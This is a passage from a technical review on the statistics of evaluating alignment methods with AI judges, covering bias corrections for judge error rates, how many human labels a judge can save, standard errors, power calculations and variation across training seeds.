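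$\Delta J$ can also be near zero when a shared correction leaves a large bias in the comparison between methods. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percentage points more of both the good and the bad responses from one method because of their style. Sensitivity rises by 0.1, specificity falls by 0.1 and $J$ doesn't change, but the bias in the corrected score is $0.1/J$, or 17 points when $J$ is 0.6. Something similar happened with Fiedler's engineering questions. The interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Fiedler's checklist includes both error rates as well as $J$, and comparing each rate between methods is more informative than $\Delta J$ alone.

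### Results on Chatbot Arena

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tested their correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged responses from six older models against those of random opponents. The researchers used a tenth of each model's pairs for calibration and the rest for testing, over 100 random splits.

| Model | Human win rate | Coverage of 95% interval | Average interval length |
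|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 0.210 |
| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 0.262 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 0.178 |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 0.193 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 0.256 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 0.267 |

The coverage is good, and slightly higher than intended. This is probably because each test set contained most of the pairs that defined the true win rate, so the test sets varied less than new samples would. The intervals are wide, though. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 differ by 6.4 points, and their intervals extend about 10 and 13 points to either side.

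The correction reduced the bias for every model, but it didn't always improve the ranking. This table shows how often the estimates put all six models in the same order as the human votes:

| Judge | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of pairs for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well. Noise from a small calibration set did more harm than GPT-4.1's bias, though noise from a larger set did less. Researchers who care only about the ranking may therefore do better without a correction, but they need human labels to find out whether their judge is good enough.

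If people have to label responses anyway, they could score the policy directly. For a random calibration set of $m$ responses and unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a lower variance than $m$ direct human labels when

$$\theta(1-\theta)>\frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0)+\theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{J^2}.$$

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the judge to help at all, whatever the true rate. If both are 0.9, the judge helps for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83. Both the task and the choice of judge affect whether the condition for helping is met. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Alpaca-13B's Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none met it, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. When they used four judges to estimate GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

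This comparison shows a weakness of the Rogan-Gladen estimate more than of judge models. The weighted prediction-powered estimate combines human labels with judge scores and can benefit from a judge that fails the condition, such as the one above with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7.

### How much labeling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on that benefit. For yes/no verdicts with randomly chosen labels, and without further assumptions about how errors depend on the prompt, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the prediction-powered estimate with the best weight. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most

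$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. If people and the judge each accept half of the responses, $\rho$ equals $2a-1$, where $a$ is their agreement:

| Agreement | Correlation | One human label is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 labels |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 labels |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 0.7 | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 labels |

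The 65% to 80% agreement typical of preference data therefore saves few human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots. Under the same assumptions, each human label combined with that judge's scores would be worth less than 1.2 human labels used alone.

Their best-known result concerns policies at least as good as the judge. If the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the share of responses that people accept, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and a label is worth at most two. For example, suppose people accept 900 of 1,000 responses and the judge makes 100 errors. In the best case, it rejects all 100 bad responses and 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and a label is worth 1.8. A judge that accepted everything would also make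 100 errors, but it would save no labels.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, using GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two for every model. On MMLU, the best judges exceeded that factor only when they assessed the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts made the reduction larger, and one more model then slightly exceeded a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues report that gains in earlier studies rarely exceeded 50%.

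The limit is less restrictive when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from 2 to 8. Newer judges may come closer to 8 on questions with a correct answer. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of JudgeBench pairs, which gives a factor of about 7 in the balanced case. On MT-Bench, where disagreement between people probably limits every judge, its agreement of 84.9% gives a factor of just under 2.

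### When the human labels are noisy

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but annotators often disagree. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Whether this is a problem depends on what the average is supposed to estimate.

If the target is the average human verdict, random disagreement between annotators widens the confidence interval but does not bias the prediction-powered estimate. Suppose 70% of people would accept a response. If one randomly chosen annotator labels it 1 or 0, the expected label is 0.7, which is the value of $h$ for that response. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to label many responses once than a few responses several times, because new responses also reduce the uncertainty about the rest of the test set.

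Disagreement is a bigger problem for the Rogan-Gladen correction, because it undermines the claim that the error rates carry over to a test set with a different share of good responses. Suppose a judge always matches the majority opinion, and each annotator matches it 85% of the time. In a calibration set where the majority accepts half of the responses, the judge's sensitivity and specificity will both appear to be 0.85. If the judge then accepts 90% of a better policy's responses, annotators would accept $0.9\times0.85+0.1\times0.15$, or 78%, but the correction returns $(0.90+0.85-1)/0.70$, or 107%. Although the judge hasn't changed, its sensitivity measured against these labels is 0.98 on the new responses and its specificity is 0.39, because most of the rejections there come from annotators who deviate from the majority.

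Using the majority vote of several annotators as the label reduces this problem but changes the target from the average verdict to the majority verdict. A response that 51% of people accept then counts the same as one that everyone accepts. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes a measure that compares the whole distribution of human ratings with the judge's, which preserves this difference.

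Systematic mistakes in the labels are more serious, because collecting more labels doesn't remove them. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic data didn't have to check facts, so correcting a judge with their labels estimates how helpful a response seems to someone who hasn't checked it. If the judge recognises an invented fact and the workers don't, the correction will move the score away from the truth. Dorner and colleagues likewise note that labels from poorly instructed crowdworkers need correcting, as a judge's do, if the goal is a more demanding standard. Calibration labels for accuracy or safety should therefore come from experts or an answer key, even if that means fewer labels.

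## Uncertainty from the choice of test prompts

Even an unbiased judge would give a policy a different average score on a different set of prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. This section treats the judge and the trained policies as fixed and calculates only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Variation between training runs and uncertainty in the calibration labels add to this uncertainty.

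### The standard error of a mean score

Let $z_i$ be the judge score on prompt $i$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these scores over the population of prompts. If the prompts are independent random draws, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(z_i)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Replacing $\sigma$ with $s$, the standard deviation of the observed scores, gives a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. About 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the population mean, which gives the interval

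$$\bar z\pm1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If scores on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.0, then with 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.063 and the interval is ±0.12. Halving the interval takes 4,000 prompts. For a win rate or harmless rate $p$, the standard deviation $s$ is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a win rate of 70% on 1,000 prompts has an interval of ±2.8 percentage points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same formula and treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. This is an idealisation, because the TL;DR posts are not a random sample of everything people might want summarised.

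### Paired differences

When two policies answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and much of this shared effect cancels in the difference. Let $d_i$ be policy A's score minus policy B's on prompt $i$. The standard error of the mean difference is $s_d/\sqrt n$, where

$$s_d^2=s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_A s_B$$

and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' scores. If both standard deviations are 2.0, 1,000 prompts give:

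| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate sets of prompts) | 0.089 | ±0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | ±0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | ±0.08 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the standard error of the difference as much as doubling the number of prompts would. A correlation of this size seems realistic. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models on tests with correct answers and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 implies when the two standard deviations are equal. The scores of policies trained from the same starting model may be more strongly correlated.

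This benefit requires scoring every method on the same test subset. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that scores on a random tenth of the items differed from full-benchmark scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points across 44 text benchmarks. Part of this error is a shift common to all models, because a subset that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the others. Testing more models doesn't average the shift away, but subtracting one model's score from another's on the same subset removes it. If each method is scored on a different subset, one can appear better just because its prompts were easier.

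Two methods can differ significantly even if their separate intervals overlap. Suppose policy A averages 7.00 and policy B 7.20, each with an interval of ±0.12. Their intervals, 6.88 to 7.12 and 7.08 to 7.32, overlap. But if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference runs from 0.08 to 0.32, which excludes zero. Even without pairing, it would run from 0.03 to 0.37. If two separate intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference excludes zero whatever the correlation.

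Two methods may differ even if the confidence interval for their difference includes zero. For example, a difference of 0.05 ± 0.12 is compatible with a lead of 0.17. To claim that two methods are practically equal, a researcher should decide before seeing the results what the largest difference is that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

When win rates are measured against a common reference, only prompts on which the two policies get different verdicts contribute to $s_d$. In the experiment by He and colleagues, RLOO's win rate on TL;DR was 1.7 points higher than that of DPO with judge preferences. With one policy per method and 1,000 shared prompts, this lead would exceed its margin of error only if the verdicts differed on fewer than about 7.5% of prompts. Readers can't tell from two averages how often the verdicts differed, so papers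 need to publish each prompt's scores, or at least the standard error of each difference.

### Test subsets

Researchers sometimes divide a test set into subsets and report how much the subset means vary. Suppose they split 1,000 prompts into five disjoint subsets of 200. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, the subset means vary by about $2.0/\sqrt{200}=0.141$, which is the standard error of one subset's mean. The overall mean averages five independent subset means, so its standard error is $0.141/\sqrt5=0.063$, the same as $2.0/\sqrt{1000}$. Printing 0.141 next to the overall mean makes that mean look less than half as precise as it is.

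Splitting the data also gives a poor estimate of the standard error, because the estimate relies on only five means. If the true value is 0.141, the standard deviation calculated from five subset means will fall between about 0.05 and 0.24 in 95% of cases. It is better to use the 1,000 individual scores directly.

Overlapping subsets cause a more serious error. Suppose a researcher repeatedly draws 200 prompts from the same pool of 1,000, returning them after each draw. Five such subsets contain only about 670 different prompts, and their average has a standard error of 0.085, which is larger than if all 1,000 prompts were scored once. After 100 draws, the subset means have a standard deviation of about 0.126, and dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ gives a standard error of 0.013. The correct figure is 0.064, because the 100 subsets still contain at most 1,000 different prompts. Repeated draws bring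 the average closer to the mean of the full test set but add no information about other prompts.

### This test set or prompts in general

A subset of 200 prompts can serve as an estimate of the mean on the full 1,000 or of the mean over prompts in general. These are different quantities, and the standard error depends on which one a researcher wants. If a test set has $N$ prompts, the squared standard error splits into two parts:

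$$\frac{s^2}{n}=\underbrace{\frac{s^2}{n}\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)}_{\text{subset against full test set}}+\underbrace{\frac{s^2}{N}}_{\text{test set against population}}.$$

*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses the same split. The factor $1-n/N$ is the finite-population correction. It is close to 1 when the subset is a small part of the test set and reaches zero when the subset is the whole test set. With a standard deviation of 2.0 and a test set of 1,000 prompts, the standard errors are:

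| Prompts scored | For the mean on this test set | For the mean over prompts in general |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.126 | 0.141 |
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| 800 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.063 |

The correction is right when the claim is about the test set itself. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), such cases include reporting performance on a published benchmark and auditing a fixed collection of items. It also suits a researcher who scores a subset to save money but wants to estimate the result on the full test set. The held-out set has about 6,200 TL;DR posts, so for a sample of 1,000 the correction narrows an interval of ±0.124 to ±0.113.

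The correction is wrong when the prompts represent a wider population, as in a claim that one alignment method is better than another. The standard error is then 0.063 even if every prompt in the test set is scored, because another test set of the same size would have given a different result. NIST, the US standards agency, separately estimates accuracy on the test set and accuracy across the wider population, calling them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A paper should state which of the two its intervals describe.

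The distinction also matters when researchers test whether an interval works. They often draw subsets from a fixed dataset and count how many intervals contain the dataset's own mean. Intervals meant for the wider population will contain that mean too often, so *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) uses a finite-population version for such checks.

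The standard error for a fully scored test set is zero only if the responses are also fixed. If the policy samples its responses, running it again on the same prompts would give a different mean.

### Prompts that share a conversation or post

The formula $s/\sqrt n$ assumes independent prompts, but the Anthropic data contain several prompts from the same conversation. If one turn of a conversation is difficult, the next probably is too. A test set built from TL;DR comparisons has the same problem if a post appears in more than one comparison.

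Clustered standard errors allow for this. In a form equivalent to the one that Miller recommends, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(z_i-\bar z)\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over conversations. It adds up the deviations within each conversation before squaring them. If they all point in the same direction, the square is large. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

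If each conversation supplies $m$ prompts, and the scores of two prompts from the same conversation have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 250 conversations, four from each, and $r$ is 0.3. The factor is then 1.38, so the interval widens from ±0.12 to ±0.17. The 1,000 prompts give the same precision as about 526 independent ones.

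The effect varies between datasets. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 and an ordinary one of 0.44 for one of Anthropic's models. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two differed by only 10%.

For a given number of prompts, it is better to take one from each of many conversations than many from a few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with school maths problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals were no wider and contained the true score only 51% of the time. In a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories,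 tasks from the same repository were much less alike than maths problems from the same template, so taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need enough clusters to work well. Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole clusters, and these intervals contained the true score in 85% of cases with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Estimating $r$ from other evaluation data and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised coverage to at least 93%. Dialogue test sets usually contain hundreds of conversations, so having too few clusters is mainly a problem for small benchmarks.

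To compare two policies, researchers can use the paired differences $d_i$ instead of the scores in the clustered formula. The adjustment may then be smaller, because a difficult conversation often lowers both policies' scores. For more than two policies, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits one model to all the scores, with a separate effect for each cluster. Unlike Miller's formula, this model assumes a similar correlation in every cluster.

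### Several responses per prompt

A policy that samples its responses at random can answer one prompt well and then badly. The variance of a single score therefore has a between-prompt part $\sigma_b^2$, which measures how the expected score varies from prompt to prompt, and a within-prompt part $\sigma_w^2$, which measures how much responses to the same prompt vary. With $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the overall mean is

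$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the error from variation within prompts. If the total score variance of 4.0 consists of 3.0 between prompts and 1.0 within them, taking four responses per prompt instead of one reduces the standard error of the mean from 0.063 to 0.057 with 1,000 prompts. Treating the 4,000 scores as independent would wrongly give 0.032.

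Extra responses help more in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels much of the between-prompt variance but none of the within-prompt variance, because the two policies generate their responses independently. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of a paired difference is 4.0, of which 2.0 lies between prompts and 2.0 within them:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt, each policy | Standard error of the difference |
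|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.045 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.032 |

A fixed number of judge calls is better used on new prompts than on extra responses to the same prompts, so extra responses make most sense when the test set has no more prompts. Sida Wang found that in paired comparisons, the variance within prompts is usually larger than the variance between prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with many responses per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. These results come from tests with correct answers, so the relative sizes of the two variances may be different for judge scores.

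Both parts can be estimated from the same data. The variance among a prompt's $K$ responses, calculated with $K-1$ in the denominator and averaged over prompts, estimates $\sigma_w^2$. The variance of the prompt averages includes response noise of $\sigma_w^2/K$, so subtracting that amount gives $\sigma_b^2$. In one of Wang's tests, with five responses per question, skipping this subtraction left an error of about 70% in the paired between-question variance, even with 2,000 questions.

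Another common practice is to run the whole evaluation several times on the same prompts and report the standard deviation of the run averages. This measures only response noise. In the example above, it would be about 0.032 for one policy, half the correct standard error. It also measures that noise imprecisely. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions and found that estimates from the five run averages had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual answers.

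Lowering the sampling temperature to zero removes the within-prompt variance but may increase the between-prompt variance. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, and the between-question variance becomes 1/4. The total is still 1/4, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. The temperature should therefore match how people will use the policy.

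### How many prompts a comparison needs

A power calculation, done before the experiment, shows how many prompts it takes to detect a difference of a given size. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates vary around the true difference $\delta$, and 80% of them will pass this threshold if $\delta$ lies a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,s_d/\sqrt n$ and solving for $n$ gives

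$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of 0.1 with a paired standard deviation of 2.0 takes $7.85\times4.0/0.01$, or about 3,100 prompts. A difference of 0.2 takes about 785 prompts, and one of 0.5 about 126. Without pairing, the variance doubles, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 6,300 prompts for each policy. With four responses per prompt, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 2,000 prompts, but 7,900 responses from each policy.

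The same formula also gives the smallest difference that an existing design can detect with a given probability. With 1,000 prompts, a true difference must be at least 0.18 to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the true difference were 0.1, the estimate would be significant only about 35% of the time. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 0.12, and so would exaggerate the true difference.

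In the MT-Bench results of He and colleagues, DAR's mean score was 0.024 higher than RLOO's. Even if the paired standard deviation were only 1.0, detecting a difference this small would require more than 13,000 prompts, many times the number in MT-Bench. The choice of prompts could easily have determined which method scored higher.

The standard deviation $s_d$ can come from a pilot study or an earlier evaluation of similar policies. If several prompts share a conversation, the required number of prompts grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)r$, with $r$ calculated from the paired differences.

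### Normal intervals, the bootstrap and small samples

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation. A program draws $n$ prompts at random from the $n$ test prompts, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the 95% confidence interval. Each bootstrap sample is as large as the original test set, unlike the overlapping subsets described earlier, so the standard deviation of the averages estimates the standard error without further division.

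For a plain average, the bootstrap gives practically the same standard error as $s/\sqrt n$, so Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. It suits a complicated statistic such as a length-controlled win rate, because the whole regression can be repeated on each bootstrap sample. All the scores for a prompt must stay together in the resampling, including both policies' scores, repeated responses and verdicts from both orders. If several prompts come from the same conversation, whole conversations should be resampled.

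A bootstrap interval includes only the uncertainty that resampling reproduces. Arena-Hard-Auto reports bootstrap intervals of up to 4%. Feuer and colleagues questioned these intervals and examined the benchmark's design choices with a single judge. The choice of reference model and the judge's prompt affected the results most, and resampling the verdicts doesn't vary either one.

With small samples, both kinds of interval tend to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with yes/no scores and found that, with 100 questions, normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap did poorly too. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but don't set a fixed threshold, because the number needed depends on the data.

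The normal and bootstrap intervals fail worst when rates are near 0% or 100%. If a judge rates all 100 of a policy's responses harmless, the observed standard deviation is zero, so both intervals run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 96.3% to 100%. The choice of interval matters less with more data. For a win rate of 98.3% on 1,000 prompts, the normal interval is 97.5% to 99.1% and the Wilson interval is 97.3% to 98.9%.

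Mean scores can fail in the same way when rare responses matter most. Suppose a policy gets a harmlessness score of 9 on 99% of prompts and 2 on the rest. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no harmful responses, in which case every score is 9 and the confidence interval has zero width. Bootstrapping gives the same interval because it only resamples the observed scores. More prompts would help, as would reporting the harmless rate with a Wilson interval.

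Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples with paired or clustered scores. These intervals combine the data with an initial assumption that all success rates are equally likely. Their simulations cover yes/no scores and F-scores (a measure of classification accuracy), so a 10-point judge scale would need a different statistical model.

### An implementation in Python

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that implements these methods. Its input is a table with one row per score and columns for the prompt, the model and the score. Optional columns record the benchmark and, when a prompt has several responses, the response number.

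To compare two models on the same prompts, the library reports the mean difference, a bootstrap interval and a p-value from a permutation test. This test repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen prompts, which flips the sign of those differences, and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Other functions calculate Wilson intervals for yes/no scores and resample whole clusters. The basic power function uses a formula for two independent proportions, so Miller's formula suits paired scores on a 10-point scale better.

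The library also corrects for multiple comparisons. Eight alignment methods form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false findings on average. Holm's method reduces the risk of false findings by requiring stronger evidence when there are more pairs to test.

Chandrahas compared the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for testing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. These gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, although gaps of that size would be significant in a single test. Only the overall accuracies were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test, which needs the results for each question, might have found some of these gaps significant.

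## Uncertainty from training seeds and from repeated judging

A developer choosing which of two trained policies to release needs enough test prompts but only one training run per policy, because users will get exactly the policies that the developer tested. A claim that one alignment method beats another also covers the policies that other people will train, so it needs several training runs with different seeds.

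### What a seed changes

The seed usually determines the order of the training examples. If a method learns from its own responses, as most methods in the experiment by He and colleagues do, the seed also determines which responses it samples, and these affect everything the policy writes later. The seed also sets the random starting weights of any new parts of the model, such as the extra output layer that PPO uses to estimate values, or the small matrices that LoRA trains in place of the full model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the data order, the sampled responses and the starting weights for LoRA.

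Some experiments fine-tune one model and then start every seed from it, which leaves out the variation from fine-tuning. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation for some of its own results. He et al. don't explain what varies across their three seeds.

Identical results from different seeds are a reason to check the code, because a bug can stop the seed from having any effect. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that DPO runs with three different seeds all scored exactly 51.18% on a maths test. The component that shuffled the training data used its own default seed, so the three runs were identical. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points.

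### How much results vary between seeds

Li's corrected runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and tested it on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO is a version of DPO without a reference model.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.36% | 0.59 |
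| IPO | 52.24% | 0.22 |
| KTO | 51.15% | 1.77 |
| DPO | 49.08% | 0.61 |
| SimPO | 38.67% | 1.78 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If results are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one. This gives 0.11 to 1.4 for IPO and 0.9 to 11 for KTO, so the table is weak evidence that IPO is more stable.

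Other experiments found much larger variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), results from a 35-billion-parameter model varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have required about 11 runs per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40. By the usual power formula, these run counts imply a seed standard deviation of about 5 points. Seed variation also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 0.3 points on one language task and 3.6 on another.

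These studies measured accuracy, but judge scores may vary differently. In *QLPO* (2026), three runs of one reinforcement-learning method had almost the same accuracy (68.7% ± 0.5), but their average response length had a standard deviation of 12%. A judge with a length bias would score these runs differently.

Some of the variation between runs comes from chance rather than differences in quality. If two of Li's policies were equally good in general but got different results on 10% of the 1,319 problems, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs, as large as the one for DPO. Random sampling of responses adds more variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) rescored fixed policies with new sampling seeds and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.3 points across three training runs.

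Scoring one frozen policy repeatedly shows how much of the variation comes from the evaluation. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) did this for a medical imaging system. A language model puts the system's output into words, and another model judges the result. Scores varied by 0.08 across training seeds and by 0.09 when the researchers froze one trained model and repeated only the wording and judging, so the seeds may have made little difference.

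### Intervals from a few runs

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the problem of variation between seeds before language models became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson et al. (2018) trained one algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five, and the two averages looked like results from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single figures when there are only a few runs.

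With few runs, the interval has to allow for the uncertainty in the standard deviation itself. The t distribution does this for normally distributed results. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar x\pm4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt3}\approx\bar x\pm2.5\,s.$$

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs leave only two independent deviations from their mean. The first few extra runs narrow the interval quickly, to about ±1.24$s$ with five runs in total and ±0.72$s$ with ten. With two runs it is ±9$s$, which is too wide to be useful.

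Papers often print "±" without defining it. DAR's helpfulness win rate in He and colleagues is 92.67% ± 1.05%. If 1.05 is the standard deviation over three seeds, the same data could also appear with these values:

| Meaning of ± | Formula | Value | Chance that the interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the runs | $s$ | 1.05 | 77% |
| Standard error of the mean | $s/\sqrt3$ | 0.61 | 58% |
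| Normal "95%" interval | $1.96\,s/\sqrt3$ | 1.19 | 81% |
| t interval | $4.30\,s/\sqrt3$ | 2.61 | 95% |

A standard deviation can be calculated in two ways. Li's two DPO runs with a larger model scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and the paper gives a standard deviation of 2.01, calculated by dividing the squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs, as the t interval requires and as Li did for another method, gives 2.84. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* avoids the ambiguity by printing its formula and stating that the values are not confidence intervals.

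Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise, because a lucky data order may help both. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two reinforcement-learning methods on maths problems with three shared seeds. The gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which gives a paired interval of 2.2 ± 0.4. Treating the six runs as unrelated gives about 2.2 ± 1.2.

With so few runs, pairing can widen the interval, because three differences require a multiplier of 4.30, while two separate groups of three with similar spread need only 2.78. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between the methods' results exceeds about 0.58. It works well when the second stage of training builds on the first. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO started from the fine-tuned model with the same seed and raised one score by 0.089 on average. The standard deviation of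 that gain over five seeds was 0.010, so the interval is ±0.012.

### The win rates of He and colleagues

He and colleagues don't define the ± in their main table. The calculations below assume that it is a standard deviation over three seeds. For two methods with three runs each, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/3}$. Welch's method, which doesn't assume that both methods vary equally between seeds, chooses the t multiplier from the degrees of freedom

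$$\nu=\frac{2\,(s_A^2+s_B^2)^2}{s_A^4+s_B^4}.$$

This gives a multiplier of about 2.8 when the standard deviations are similar and nearly 4.3 when one is much larger. These are the results for DAR and its strongest rival on each task:

| Task | DAR | Strongest rival | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 98.27 ± 0.55 | Best-of-n fine-tuning, 98.07 ± 0.51 | 0.20 | −1.0 to 1.4 |
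| Helpfulness | 92.67 ± 1.05 | SLiC, 90.86 ± 0.21 | 1.81 | −0.7 to 4.3 |
| Harmlessness | 85.84 ± 0.36 | IPO, 84.89 ± 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.2 to 1.7 |

There is no detectable difference between DAR and SLiC on summaries. The helpfulness result depends on whether their scores vary equally between seeds, which three runs are too few to check. If they do, a pooled estimate gives an interval of 0.1 to 3.5, which just excludes zero. But their observed standard deviations differ by a factor of five, so the wider interval, which doesn't assume equal variance, is the safer choice.

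The interval for DAR's harmlessness lead over IPO excludes zero, but this is one of 21 comparisons, with seven other methods on each of three tasks. After Holm's correction over the seven harmlessness comparisons alone, only DAR's leads over PPO and over DPO with stored preferences remain significant. The lead over IPO also loses significance if ± means a standard error, because the interval then runs from −0.4 to 2.3.

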